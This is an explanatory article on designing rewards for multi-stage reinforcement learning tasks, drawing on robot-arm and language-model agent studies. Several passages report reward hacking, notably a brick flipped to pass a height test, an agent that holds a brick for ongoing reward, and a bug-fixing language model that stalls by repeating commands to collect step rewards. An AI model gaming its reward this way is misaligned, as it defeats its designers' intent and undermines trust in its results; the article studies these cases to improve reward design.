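# Designing rewards for reinforcement learning tasks made of several parts

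## What a compositional task is and what its reward must do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a reward function turns the result into a number, the reward. Over thousands or millions of attempts, the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The designer has to know how to rate attempts at the task, but not how to do it. Roy explains in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this freedom let a program overtake the best human Go player in 2016. It also means the reward function has to contain the designer's whole description of the task.

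Writing a reward function for a single movement can be easy. But most jobs that people want a robot to do consist of several simpler ones. For example, a robot arm may have to reach for a box, grasp it, carry it around a shelf and set it down on the other side. Reward design for compositional tasks is the problem of writing one function that trains the robot to do all of this and nothing else.

### The basic terms

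Reinforcement learning usually divides time into discrete steps. At each step the agent observes the state, a description of the current situation. For a robot arm, this includes the angles and speeds of its joints and the positions of nearby objects. The agent then chooses an action, such as a new set of target angles. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state to a stopping point. In *CompoSuite*, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, Mendez, Hussing and colleagues (2022) let an episode run for 500 steps.

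Training aims to maximise the return, the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Even with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds only 0.37 to the return at the start, and one that arrives after 500 steps adds less than 0.007.

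Most of the theory also assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent can then choose well without knowing what happened earlier. This assumption is hard to satisfy even in simple tasks made of several parts.

### How tasks combine

A compositional task is one that can be built systematically from simpler tasks. *Solving Compositional Reinforcement Learning Problems via Task Reduction* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021) credits the idea to Singh's *Transfer of Learning Across Compositions of Sequential Tasks* (1991), which dealt with tasks done one after another. Researchers have since used the word for several other structures, and a reward that suits one structure may not suit another.

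The original compositional tasks were sequences of stages. To get milk from the fridge, you must open the door, take out the carton and close the door, in that order. Singh (1992), in *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks*, tested such tasks in a simulated room of 8 by 8 squares with three marked locations, A, B and C. Each composite task was a list of locations to visit in order. The robot received −0.05 for every move and 1.0 only on finishing the whole list. If the list is A then B, a robot arriving at B receives the 1.0 only if it has already visited A, so the reward depends on more than its position. Singh restored the Markov assumption by adding one bit to the state for each simpler task, to record whether the robot had done it.

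Sometimes the robot has to discover that a task has two stages. In an example from Li and colleagues, a robot must push a box to a target on the far side of a wall with a small doorway. It can simply push the box through if the doorway is clear, but if a second, longer box blocks the way, it has to move that box aside first, even though the goal mentions only the first box.

Other requirements apply at the same time. Anyone carrying a full cup of coffee across a room has to reach the other side and keep the cup level the whole way. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) calls the first kind of requirement "achieve b", which an episode satisfies if condition b holds at some step, and the second "ensuring b", which requires b to hold at every step. A robot that must place an object and avoid an obstacle has one requirement of each kind.

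Adding up a separate reward for each aim changes the meaning of the combined task. Suppose placing the object earns 1 and each collision subtracts 0.1. A robot that hits the obstacle once while placing the object still earns 0.9 before discounting, and if the collision saves enough steps, discounting may make it the better choice. That could be acceptable for some pairs of aims, but *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of moving objects quickly while avoiding collisions with a wall or a person, where the designer will want avoiding collisions to take priority over speed.

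Conditions and loops make the order of steps depend on what the agent finds. Someone clearing up after dinner loads plates into the dishwasher until the sink is empty, but runs the dishwasher first if it is already full. A fixed list of steps can't describe this task because the number of repetitions isn't known beforehand. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) describes a formalism that covers sequences, conditionals and loops.

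A compositional task can also include a choice between routes. In a nine-room grid from *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021), the agent has to visit either of two corners and then a third. The first two are about equally hard to reach, but walls block the direct path from one of them to the final corner. Rewarding the agent for reaching "either corner" would give the same reward for the bad choice as for the good one. Similar structures appear outside robotics. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) builds instructions for phone-operating agents from templates for ordered steps, steps that are all necessary, alternatives and nested sub-tasks.

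In free combination, a task is made by choosing one option from each of several sets, and the parts have no order. A cook who can fry or bake, and who has fish and potatoes, can make four dishes. CompoSuite has four robot arms, four objects, four obstacles and four objectives, and each task combines one of each, which gives 256 tasks. In one, an IIWA arm has to get round a wall, pick up a dumbbell and place it in a bin. In another, a Jaco arm has to pass through a doorway, pick up a plate and put it on a shelf. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022) warns against confusing these parts with stages. Every movement has to suit the arm, the object, the obstacle and the objective together.

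A single task can have several of these structures. The dumbbell task has ordered stages and an obstacle to avoid throughout, and it shares each of its components with dozens of other tasks.

### What the agent receives, and what the designer measures

A sparse reward pays only when the agent has completed the whole task. Li and colleagues write theirs as

r = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise,

where d(s, g) is the distance between the current state and the goal, and δ is the tolerance. It is short and fairly hard to misunderstand. It also gives the agent nothing to go on before its first success, and after that success the agent still faces the problem of credit assignment, working out which of several hundred earlier actions mattered.

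A dense reward gives graded feedback at most steps, for instance by increasing as the gripper gets closer to the object. A stage reward gives the agent credit for reaching a stage or for being in it. CompoSuite offers a sparse version of its tasks, but Mendez and colleagues call the resulting exploration problem extremely hard and supply a dense reward that leads the agent through the stages.

Dense rewards take work to design. According to *Plan-Seq-Learn* (2024), the makers of Meta-World, a widely used set of robot tasks, put considerable engineering into theirs and often exploited the geometry of the particular objects. Hand-made dense rewards are also brittle when the environment or the arrangement of objects changes, according to *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

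Both kinds of reward differ from the benchmark score, which the designer uses to judge the trained policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for improving rewards by trial and error, illustrates this with a robot that should pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward might be a sum of three terms, for reaching, lifting and holding. The score is the share of test episodes with a successful two-second hold. A policy that lifts the cube but drops it every time earns reward for reaching and lifting, but scores zero.

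When the reward is sparse, it can be nearly the same as the evaluation metric, since both may use the same test for success. When the reward is dense, the designer trains the agent on a different quantity from the one they care about.

### The reward design problem

That gap need not be a defect. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated it as a freedom that the designer can use. They asked which reward, given to a particular learning agent, leads to the best result on a separate measure, which they called fitness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the problem in this form:

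R* ∈ argmax over R of E[F(A(R))]

The learning procedure A uses a candidate reward R to produce a policy, and F measures how well that policy performs. The best reward, R*, is one that gives the highest average value of F. In the 2009 version, F covers the agent's whole lifetime, including the early period when it performs poorly, so a reward that speeds up learning directly raises F.

One of their experiments is in effect a small compositional task. An agent lives in a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, so it has to keep going back for water.

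The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Rewards based only on hunger, the one thing fitness depends on, did worse than many of the others. The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so drinking raised a hungry agent's reward by 0.04. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only one included some penalty for thirst. The size of that penalty mattered a good deal, because agents with too strong an incentive to drink did not eat often enough.

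In a second experiment, with 54,000 candidate rewards, the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward still favoured opening boxes, and agents trained with it were ready when the food arrived.

Rewarding an intermediate stage can raise the final score even when that stage is worth nothing in itself, but the right amount of reward is hard to guess. Both findings carry over to a robot arm, though the exact numbers will not, because these are toy worlds with a simple learning algorithm.

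Finding the amount takes many training steps, because no formula predicts how good a policy a reward function will produce, so each candidate R must be scored through a complete training run. One lifetime of 75,000 steps for each of the 3,240 rewards already comes to 243 million steps, and Singh and colleagues also averaged over sampled environments and repeated the runs with different learning settings. That is feasible in a grid world. For robot simulations, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example of five rounds with ten candidates each and a million steps per candidate, or 50 million steps in all. A physical robot acting 20 times a second would need about 29 days of uninterrupted movement to take that many steps.

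Inspecting a reward is a poor substitute for training a policy with it. In one run from the same paper, a language model wrote eight rewards for a button-pressing task, and all eight passed the checks on their code. After a million training steps with each, the best reward produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

### Two demands on one function

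A good reward must let the agent learn in a reasonable time, and the behaviour that maximises it must be the behaviour the designer wanted. Roy treats these requirements as the problems of exploration and alignment, and observes that they often conflict.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) starts from the fact that many reward functions have the same optimal behaviour, but agents learn faster from some than from others. So a designer can in principle speed up learning without changing the optimal behaviour, but risks changing it by accident.

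Suppose a designer gives a reward of 0.5 for every step on which the gripper holds an object above a bin, and a single reward of 1 for dropping it in, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, hovering for 500 steps returns about 50, while dropping the object returns 1. An agent that hovers is therefore maximizing the reward it was given. Earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want is usually called reward hacking.

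Specialists make errors of this kind too. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) cites a review by Knox and colleagues of published reward functions for autonomous driving. Under the most risk-averse of these functions, a policy would still count as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

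Composition makes the first demand harder to meet because the chances of completing each part multiply. Placing an object in CompoSuite means reaching, grasping, lifting, approaching and lowering. If random movement managed each of these once in ten tries, independently, it would complete all five about once in 100,000 episodes, and a sparse reward would give no signal in the rest. Dense feedback does not always help. On Robosuite, a set of simulated tasks with less carefully shaped rewards than Meta-World's, *Plan-Seq-Learn* reports that tasks with more than one stage tend to leave the agent in a local optimum, where every small change in behaviour lowers the return although a much better policy exists.

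The second demand becomes harder to meet because the agent can pursue each extra reward for its own sake. *AtomicRL* (2026) compared reward densities on long robot tasks and found that, with its own training algorithm, rewards for finished stages worked better than denser rewards for continuous progress. The paper's explanation is that dense feedback helps while the policy rarely succeeds, but later dilutes the signal from success and draws the agent towards local gains.

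Even the test for success is harder to write for a compositional task. CompoSuite counts a pushing task as solved when the object is near the goal. By that test alone, a robot that carried the object there would also pass, so Mendez and colleagues end a pushing episode as soon as the robot lifts the object more than a small distance off the table.

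## When a reward for success alone is enough

The cheapest reward to write is a test for the finished task, but in a task with several stages the first success can take a very long time to arrive. Suppose a task has three stages, and a robot moving at random gets through each of them one time in 100. If the stages are independent, it completes all three in

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

of its episodes. At 500 steps an episode and 20 steps a second, a million episodes take 289 days of continuous movement, and even then the chance of having seen a single success is only about 63%.

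Penalising failure does not help distinguish one failed attempt from another. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) describes a common variant in which the reward is 0 when the goal is met and −1 otherwise. A failed episode then receives −1 at every step, whatever the robot did.

A robot that passes each of three stages half the time completes only one episode in eight. Most methods that keep a sparse reward raise the robot's chance of completing an episode.

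Once the agent starts to succeed, credit assignment is still a problem. Many algorithms handle it by learning a value function, which estimates the expected return from each state. After a success, the estimates for the last few states rise first. Later episodes that reach those states raise the estimates for the states before them, so credit moves backwards through the task.

In a long episode, discounting shrinks a distant reward to almost nothing. Setting γ = 1 avoids this, but Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, found that returns from the same state then vary much more between attempts, which makes the value function harder to learn. In their simulated tasks, which last up to 2,000 steps, PPO, a standard training algorithm, did worse without discounting than with it. When they had the value network estimate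 the spread of the return as well as its average, training without discounting matched or beat standard PPO with discounting on every task. Denser rewards alone don't stop discounting from making an agent short-sighted, as it did in one task that already gave the robot a reward of 1 for each of 15 zones it visited.

### Starting from behaviour that sometimes works

Demonstrations are the obvious way to get early successes. They can also be used to learn a reward function, but here they serve only as examples of behaviour. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) combined them with a reward that changed only when the object was within 5 cm of its target. On three simulated tasks (pushing a block, sliding a puck, and lifting a block to a point in the air), this worked clearly better than training without demonstrations.

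Demonstrations can come from an automatic controller instead of a person. In *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL* (2026), policies trained from a controller's demonstrations on Spot, a four-legged robot, finished their tasks faster than the controller did. A sparse reward makes this possible because it does not prescribe how the agent should make progress. Easy tasks needed few demonstrations, but tasks that used the whole body needed far more.

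A reward for success alone can be enough when training starts from a pretrained policy. Many recent robot projects start from a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), such a model receives a single reward of 0 or 1 after each episode.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ERA*, measured how much the results of reinforcement learning depend on the model it starts from. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on simulated household and robot-arm tasks. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it scored 0 on everything. When the model first imitated recorded examples, the same training took it to 64% on the kinds of household task it had practised and 36% on kinds it had not. Across several sets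 of imitation data, scores before and after reinforcement learning were strongly correlated (0.88 to 0.97).

### Training on a physical robot

A physical robot cannot practise for 289 days, and every attempt wears it out a little, so researchers often have a person take over when the robot goes wrong. A common baseline is HIL-SERL, the method of *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which learns from demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses a typical set-up, in which the robot gets 20 successful demonstrations for each task and then practises while a person corrects the arm through a hand-held controller.

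When a person can step in to correct the agent, the reward can be very simple. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 at every other step. Before discounting, finishing at step 50 returns about 7.5 and finishing at step 100 about 5, so the reward also favors speed. The method copies the person in states where the corrections are reliable and follows its own value function elsewhere, so it can end up outperforming the person. *BEE* (2026) uses the corrections to train a separate model that suggests fixes to a pretrained policy. On three real tasks, it needed fewer interventions than the methods it was compared with, which matters because human attention is scarce.

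In two recent experiments, adding rewards for progress to a sparse reward improved results. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a robot learning to insert a plug took about 45 minutes to reach ten successes in a row with a sparse reward, and 15 minutes when a learned model added rewards for progress. The comparison used one run per method on a short task. *DenseReward* (2026) started from a pretrained policy and allowed only a small number of attempts. Reinforcement learning with the sparse reward alone reached a success rate of 60% at stacking cups and 40% at putting a ball in a basket. Adding a progress reward raised these rates to 80% and 70%.

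A poor result can come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. In *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026), HIL-SERL had an average success rate of 40% on three real tasks after 160 minutes and never succeeded at one of them, resetting a pot. A different training algorithm averaged 75% in the same time and reset the pot in 55% of tests.

### Turning failures into successes at other goals

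A robot told to push a block to point A may push it to point B instead. The attempt fails, but it is still an example of how to push a block to B. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) introduced a method of the same name that learns from such examples.

The policy takes the goal as an input along with the state, so one network can learn to reach many goals. The training program stores the state, action, next state, goal and reward for every step of every episode. In the method described in *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), the program then adds k copies of each step, replacing the goal in each copy with a state the robot reached later in the same episode and recomputing the reward. If a push moved the block to position B, that push counts as a success in a copy whose goal is B. With k = 4, a failed episode of 50 steps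 yields about 200 extra steps with goals the robot did reach.

Using this method and a binary reward, a robot arm learned to push, slide and pick up objects. The same algorithm failed without relabelling. The pick-and-place policy also worked on a physical robot with no further training.

Of the three tasks, only pick-and-place has a clear sequence of stages, and relabelling was not enough for it. The original experiments started from favourable states, a form of help also used for stacking bricks. When *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* left this out, relabelling alone always failed, probably because a robot that never grasps the block only sees it on the table, so relabelling only produces goals on the table.

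The method also needs a goal that is a state of the world. The program can replace "block at A" with "block at B", but it has no such easy replacement for "keep the cup level all the way".

### Reducing a hard task to an easier one

Task reduction builds long behaviours out of short ones that the agent already knows. Li and colleagues devised it in 2021 for problems such as the doorway blocked by a long box. Their agent learns a policy that can be given any goal, and a value function V(s, g) that estimates how well the policy can get from state s to goal g. Because the reward is 0 or 1, this value behaves much like a probability of success.

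When the agent fails to get from a starting state s_A to a goal g_A, it looks for an intermediate state s_B that maximises

V(s_A, s_B) × V(s_B, g_A).

The first factor is high if s_B is easy to reach, and the second is high if the rest of the task is easy from there. Suppose pushing the box at the blocked doorway has a value of 0.05, nudging the long box slightly has a value of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, pushing it to the far end of the table has a value of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and moving it just clear of the doorway has a value of 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. The agent would then move the long box just clear of the doorway.

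The search uses only the value function, so the agent doesn't have to move. The program samples possible states at random, considers only those in which one object has moved, and keeps the best two. If the product is above a threshold, the agent tries the plan. It goes to s_B first and, if it gets close enough, continues to g_A.

If both halves succeed, the agent joins the two recordings into a demonstration of the whole task and trains its policy to imitate it. Training gives more weight to steps whose result was better than the value function predicted. This self-imitation lets the agent progress to longer tasks. Once the policy can clear the doorway and push the box through in one attempt, the agent can reduce harder tasks to that one.

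The search helps even without the imitation. With a half-trained policy, it raised success on 1,000 blocked-doorway tasks from 40.6% to 76.4%. On 1,000 random tasks, which rarely need a detour, it made no difference (77.1% and 77.2%).

The full method had a harder test in stacking, where the robot had to get a particular box to a point that might be in the air. For a point three boxes high, it had to build the lower part of the tower first. These are the average success rates over three training runs:

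| Training method | 1 box | 2 boxes | 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 96% | 94% | 25% |
| Sparse reward, imitating its own successes | 89% | 96% | 28% |
| Dense reward for distance to the goal | 93% | 67% | 27% |
| Task reduction with self-imitation | 96% | 98% | 89% |

All four methods included hindsight relabelling and a curriculum in which the share of simple pick-and-place tasks fell from 70% to 30%, so these aids alone don't explain the agent's success with three boxes. Imitating its own successes was not enough either, because without task reduction the agent had few successes of the right kind to imitate. The dense reward did worse than the sparse one on two boxes, presumably because it rewarded the robot for bringing a box closer to a point in the air but not for first building something underneath. The agent trained with task reduction also found its own method, which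 was to stack two boxes, pick up both together and set them on the third.

However, the agent needs to restart from states of its choosing during training. A simulator can do this instantly, but on a real table someone has to put the boxes back. Li and colleagues suggested storing earlier solutions to avoid the restarts, but did not try this. They also assumed that the agent could observe everything relevant.

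### How much detail to put in the reward

Chen and colleagues tested whether an agent that already succeeds sometimes would learn better from a more detailed reward. They added two kinds of reward to the one for success. The agent received the first kind when it reached each subgoal for the first time, such as satisfying one of the conditions of a household task. The second kind depended on the agent's behaviour. In household tasks, it penalised actions that the simulator could not carry out, and in robot-arm tasks, it scored the agent's description of what it saw.

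On EB-ALFRED, which has household tasks that take many steps, the two additions together raised success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 46% to 60%. Either one alone helped only a little. On EB-Manipulation, which has shorter robot-arm tasks, both together added just 2.1 points. That is two more tasks completed if the test had 96 tasks, which fits the published scores.

Chen and colleagues conclude that dense rewards matter most in long tasks. That is plausible, but length was not the only difference. The arm received its subgoal reward only for getting near the right object, not for grasping or placing it, so it may simply have had a less useful reward.

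Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, kept the task fixed and varied the reward. They trained language models of three sizes on TravelPlanner, a task in which an agent searches for things such as flights and hotels, then writes an itinerary. The itinerary must pass two groups of checks, one for common sense and one for the user's requirements, such as a budget.

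The sparse reward gave credit only if every check passed. The semi-sparse reward also gave credit for passing all the checks in a group, and the dense reward added credit for the share of checks passed in each group. The curriculum started with the dense reward and moved to the sparse one. All three rewards came at the end of the episode, so "dense" here means a more detailed final score, without feedback during the episode.

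In the table, the first number is the success rate on TravelPlanner and the second is the average score on seven question-answering tests that the models had not trained for, both in per cent. The columns give model size in billions of parameters.

| Reward | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 / 11.5 | 12.2 / 30.7 | 19.7 / 41.9 |
| Sparse | 33.8 / 21.8 | 46.6 / 31.6 | 60.9 / 38.7 |
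| Semi-sparse | 30.1 / 25.6 | 48.2 / 34.2 | 58.9 / 42.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 / 24.3 | 47.0 / 31.6 | 62.8 / 36.7 |
| Curriculum | 34.9 / 16.9 | 49.9 / 35.0 | 57.0 / 41.1 |

It is safer to conclude from Wu and colleagues' results that the choice of reward made little difference. They conclude that a sparse reward alone is suboptimal because it never came first, but it came second at two of the three sizes and was only 1.1 to 3.3 points behind the winner. With 1,000 test queries, each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

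On the question-answering tests, the largest model's score fell from 41.9% to 36.7% after training with the dense reward. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that a very detailed reward makes a model too specialised. But detail can't be the whole explanation, because the sparse reward also lowered the score, to 38.7%, and the two rewards gave the same score at the middle model size.

The starting point mattered far more. Before this training, the models had imitated 1,198 successful examples from a stronger model. The algorithm then ran each query eight times and compared the results, so under a sparse reward the model learned nothing from a query if all eight attempts failed. After imitation, the smallest model succeeded 6.9% of the time, so about 44% of its groups of eight would contain a success if all queries were equally hard. Without imitation, even the largest model succeeded only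 0.1% of the time, and under the same assumption fewer than 1% of its groups would contain a success.

The mix of training tasks also affected the results. The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 49.9% of the time when trained on easy, medium and hard queries, but only 25.9% when trained on hard ones alone. Both runs used the curriculum, which begins with the dense reward, so that reward's extra detail did not make up for the lack of easier tasks.

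### Making step rewards depend on the result

Rewards for individual steps can harm training when success is very rare. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to fix software bugs. The model had 15 turns to run commands, edit files and submit a patch. A patch that passed the tests earned 10 and one that failed earned 0. An empty patch earned −1, and running out of turns without submitting earned −2. The model could also earn up to 0.4 per turn for writing a command in the right format, running it without an error and choosing a useful tool.

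A model can collect more total reward by never finishing than by submitting a failed patch. Running harmless commands for all 15 turns earns 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4, while submitting a failed patch after five turns earns 2. Passing the tests would earn much more, but this model almost never passed them.

During training, the model learned to repeat a text-search command until it ran out of turns. Its total reward kept rising while the share of tasks in which it submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4%.

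Sun and colleagues fixed this with a gate, which counts the step rewards only if the final result is good enough. In the main experiment, that meant submitting a patch that changed something. Under this rule, the model that stalls gets −2, and the one with the failed patch keeps its 2. The share of tasks with a submission rose to 93.8% after 75 training updates, then fell to 80.6% after 100.

The share of bugs the model fixed stayed at 0.2% throughout. The gate stopped the model from stalling and taught it to submit a patch, but the step rewards counted even when the patch failed. Requiring a patch that passes the tests would fix this, but so few patches passed that the step rewards almost never counted, and the model took longer to learn to submit than with a looser gate.

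### Deciding whether to stop here

Before adding another reward, a designer should measure how often the starting policy succeeds. If it never succeeds in 100 trial episodes, its true success rate is probably below 3%, and more demonstrations or easier versions of the task are likely to help more than a new reward. A success rate of 7% was enough for the smallest TravelPlanner model, though a language model can attempt a task thousands of times and a robot arm usually can't.

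The success test also has to be sound, because the agent gets no other reward and will learn to exploit any loophole it finds in the test.

After that, the choice depends mostly on time. The plug-inserting robot needed an extra half hour with the sparse reward, which is probably less time than it takes to design and check a better reward for one short task. Over 100 such tasks, the extra time would come to 50 hours. On a long task with no demonstrations, no easier versions and no way to restart from the middle, the robot has no realistic chance of reaching success with a sparse reward, so the designer has to reward some of the stages along the way.

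## Writing a reward for each stage by hand

To reward the stages of a task, a designer lists them, writes a test for each one and decides how much reward to give for it. For stacking one toy brick on another, the stages are reaching the first brick, grasping it and putting it on top of the second. Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm on this task in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017). The robotics is now dated, but the paper is still a useful account of stage rewards because it gives the complete reward, compares four versions of it and frankly describes three failures.

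### Four rewards for stacking a brick

The arm had six joints and a three-fingered gripper. Each episode began with two Duplo bricks on a table and lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, so the robot had 7.5 seconds to stack them. Its policy network received the arm's joint angles and speeds, the positions of both bricks and their distances from the gripper.

A sparse reward was enough for either half of the task. With the best settings, the first agents learned to lift a brick off the table after about 2,000 episodes, and to stack a brick that was already in the gripper after about 1,300. For the whole task, the sparse reward taught them nothing. Popov and colleagues therefore wrote these components:

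| Component | What it measures | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick is on the second | 1 |
| Distance to the brick | How close the gripper is to the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Distance to the stack | How close the brick in the gripper is to its place on the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |

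The robot received these amounts at every step it spent in the stage, and success did not end the episode, so a policy that stacked the bricks early could collect more than 100 in total.

The researchers trained ten agents with each of four combinations. They then repeated the experiment with some episodes starting from a partly solved state, in which the robot already held the first brick.

| Reward | Both bricks always start on the table | Some episodes start with a brick in the gripper |
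|---|---|---|
| Stack | No learning | No learning |
| Grasp, stack | Agents learn to grasp, very slowly | Some agents learn to stack |
| Reach, grasp, stack | Agents learn to grasp much sooner, but get no further | Better results |
| All three, plus both distances | Agents learn to stack | Agents learn to stack faster and more reliably |

The grasp reward worked, though slowly, because the robot sometimes lifted a brick while exploring. The reach reward made that happen sooner. Neither reward helped after the grasp. The robot still had to carry the brick to the other one, line them up and let go, and without the distance terms its reward did not improve until it had done all three.

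The distance terms filled this gap. Popov and colleagues added both at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. But the agents could already reach and grasp without them, so the reward for carrying probably accounts for the improvement. Learning the full task took less than 10 million steps, which would be under ten hours of practice for 16 robots working in parallel. A trained policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 tests from random starting positions.

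Starting from partly solved states also allowed a simpler reward. When episodes began at random points along successful attempts, which gave a finer spread of starting points, the sparse reward was enough for all the agents to learn to stack within a million steps. That is about a tenth of the practice, and nobody had to choose stage rewards. However, the successful attempts came from a controller that could already do the task. On a physical robot, a human demonstrator could instead perform the first part of the task and then hand over to the agent.

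The learning algorithm also mattered. When the brick started in the gripper, the standard algorithm, which updated its networks once per step, made no visible progress in a million steps. With 40 updates per step, the first agents succeeded after 200,000 steps. Both versions used the same sparse reward, so a designer who had seen only the slower one might have started rewriting a reward that was good enough.

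### Three ways the reward went wrong

While developing the reward components, Popov and colleagues saw the robot learn a grip that was useless for stacking. Any grip can pass a test for height, including one with a finger under the brick, where the other brick has to go. An agent that has never stacked anything gets no extra reward for choosing a better grip, and may get less. Suppose an awkward grip takes 10 steps and a useful one takes 20. If the agent then receives 0.25 per step forever for holding the brick, with γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 22.6 for the awkward grip and 20.4 for the useful one.

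How a robot finishes one stage of a task can determine whether it is able to do the next. The designer could write a stricter test for the grasp, but would first have to work out which grips are suitable for stacking. Another option is to start some episodes with the brick already well held. The agent then practices stacking from good grips, and can learn a value function that predicts more reward from them.

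Another agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because stacking meant giving up the grasp reward some time before the stack reward began.

A third problem was that the robot flipped the brick over. The grasp test relied on a brick being 3 cm above the table only if the arm is holding it. That is reasonable for the brick as a whole, but the program measured the height of its bottom face. According to Krakovna's *Specification gaming*, a post on rewards that agents satisfy in unintended ways, the robot got a fixed reward once that face was above 3 cm. Turning the brick upside down puts the bottom face on top. Placing the brick upside down on the other one would also have earned this reward, but it would have been harder and earned no more reward.

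Here the designers chose the right stage to reward but measured it wrongly. Krakovna suggests that a fuller test for stacking would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Designers can easily leave out one such condition, and a better learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. Measurements are also harder to get on a physical robot, because a laboratory needs extra equipment to track the bricks, while a simulator provides their exact positions.

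### When holding pays better than finishing

The agent that would not let go can be understood with a little arithmetic. Suppose a robot has picked up the brick and holding it pays 0.25 per step. With γ = 0.99, holding for ever returns

0.25 + 0.25γ + 0.25γ² + … = 0.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 25.

If stacking ends the episode with a single reward of 1, even an immediate and certain success is worth 24 less than holding. The final reward would have to exceed 25 to make stacking worth more than holding, or exceed 30 if stacking took another 20 steps.

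The reward in the experiment was better than this because it went on paying 1 per step after the robot had stacked the bricks. Suppose the robot needs 20 unpaid steps to stack them, and then collects 1 per step for ever. At the moment of decision, success is worth

0.99²⁰ × 100 ≈ 81.8.

If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the robot should try only when its chance of success, p, satisfies

p × 81.8 > 25, or p > 0.31.

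A well-trained robot easily succeeds at stacking more than 31% of the time, but a beginner does not. The beginner can only improve by attempting to stack, and each attempt lowers its expected return until its success rate reaches 31%. Random exploration may still produce enough attempts for it to improve, even though the reward discourages them.

The threshold depends on how bad a failure is. If the robot could pick a dropped brick back up in 30 steps, a failed attempt would still be worth 0.99⁵⁰ × 25 ≈ 15.1, and trying would be worthwhile from a success rate of about 15%.

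Whether stacking is worth the risk also depends on the time left. Ignoring discounting, a robot with 100 steps left can collect a reward of 25 by holding the brick or 80 by stacking it successfully, so it again needs a success rate of about 31% to break even. With 40 steps left, the rewards are 10 and 20, and the robot needs a success rate of 50%. With 26 steps left, holding yields 6.5, while stacking yields only 6 even if it is certain to succeed. In a 150-step episode, an agent that is still slow at grasping may often reach the brick too late for stacking to be worth the risk.

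The distance reward for carrying makes it easier to find the second brick, but it also makes waiting there more rewarding. If it replaces the flat grasp reward, as its range of 0.25 to 0.5 suggests, a robot that holds the brick in position can earn nearly 0.5 per step, or about 50 in the long run. If letting go means five steps without reward, the robot must succeed about 53% of the time for letting go to be worth more than holding on. But it only has to release a brick that it has already lined up, which is much easier than completing the whole move. This may be why the full reward worked despite the higher threshold.

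Before training, a designer can do the same calculation for each stage to find the total reward a robot would get if it stopped there. A reward table can fail this check even if each stage gives more reward than the last.

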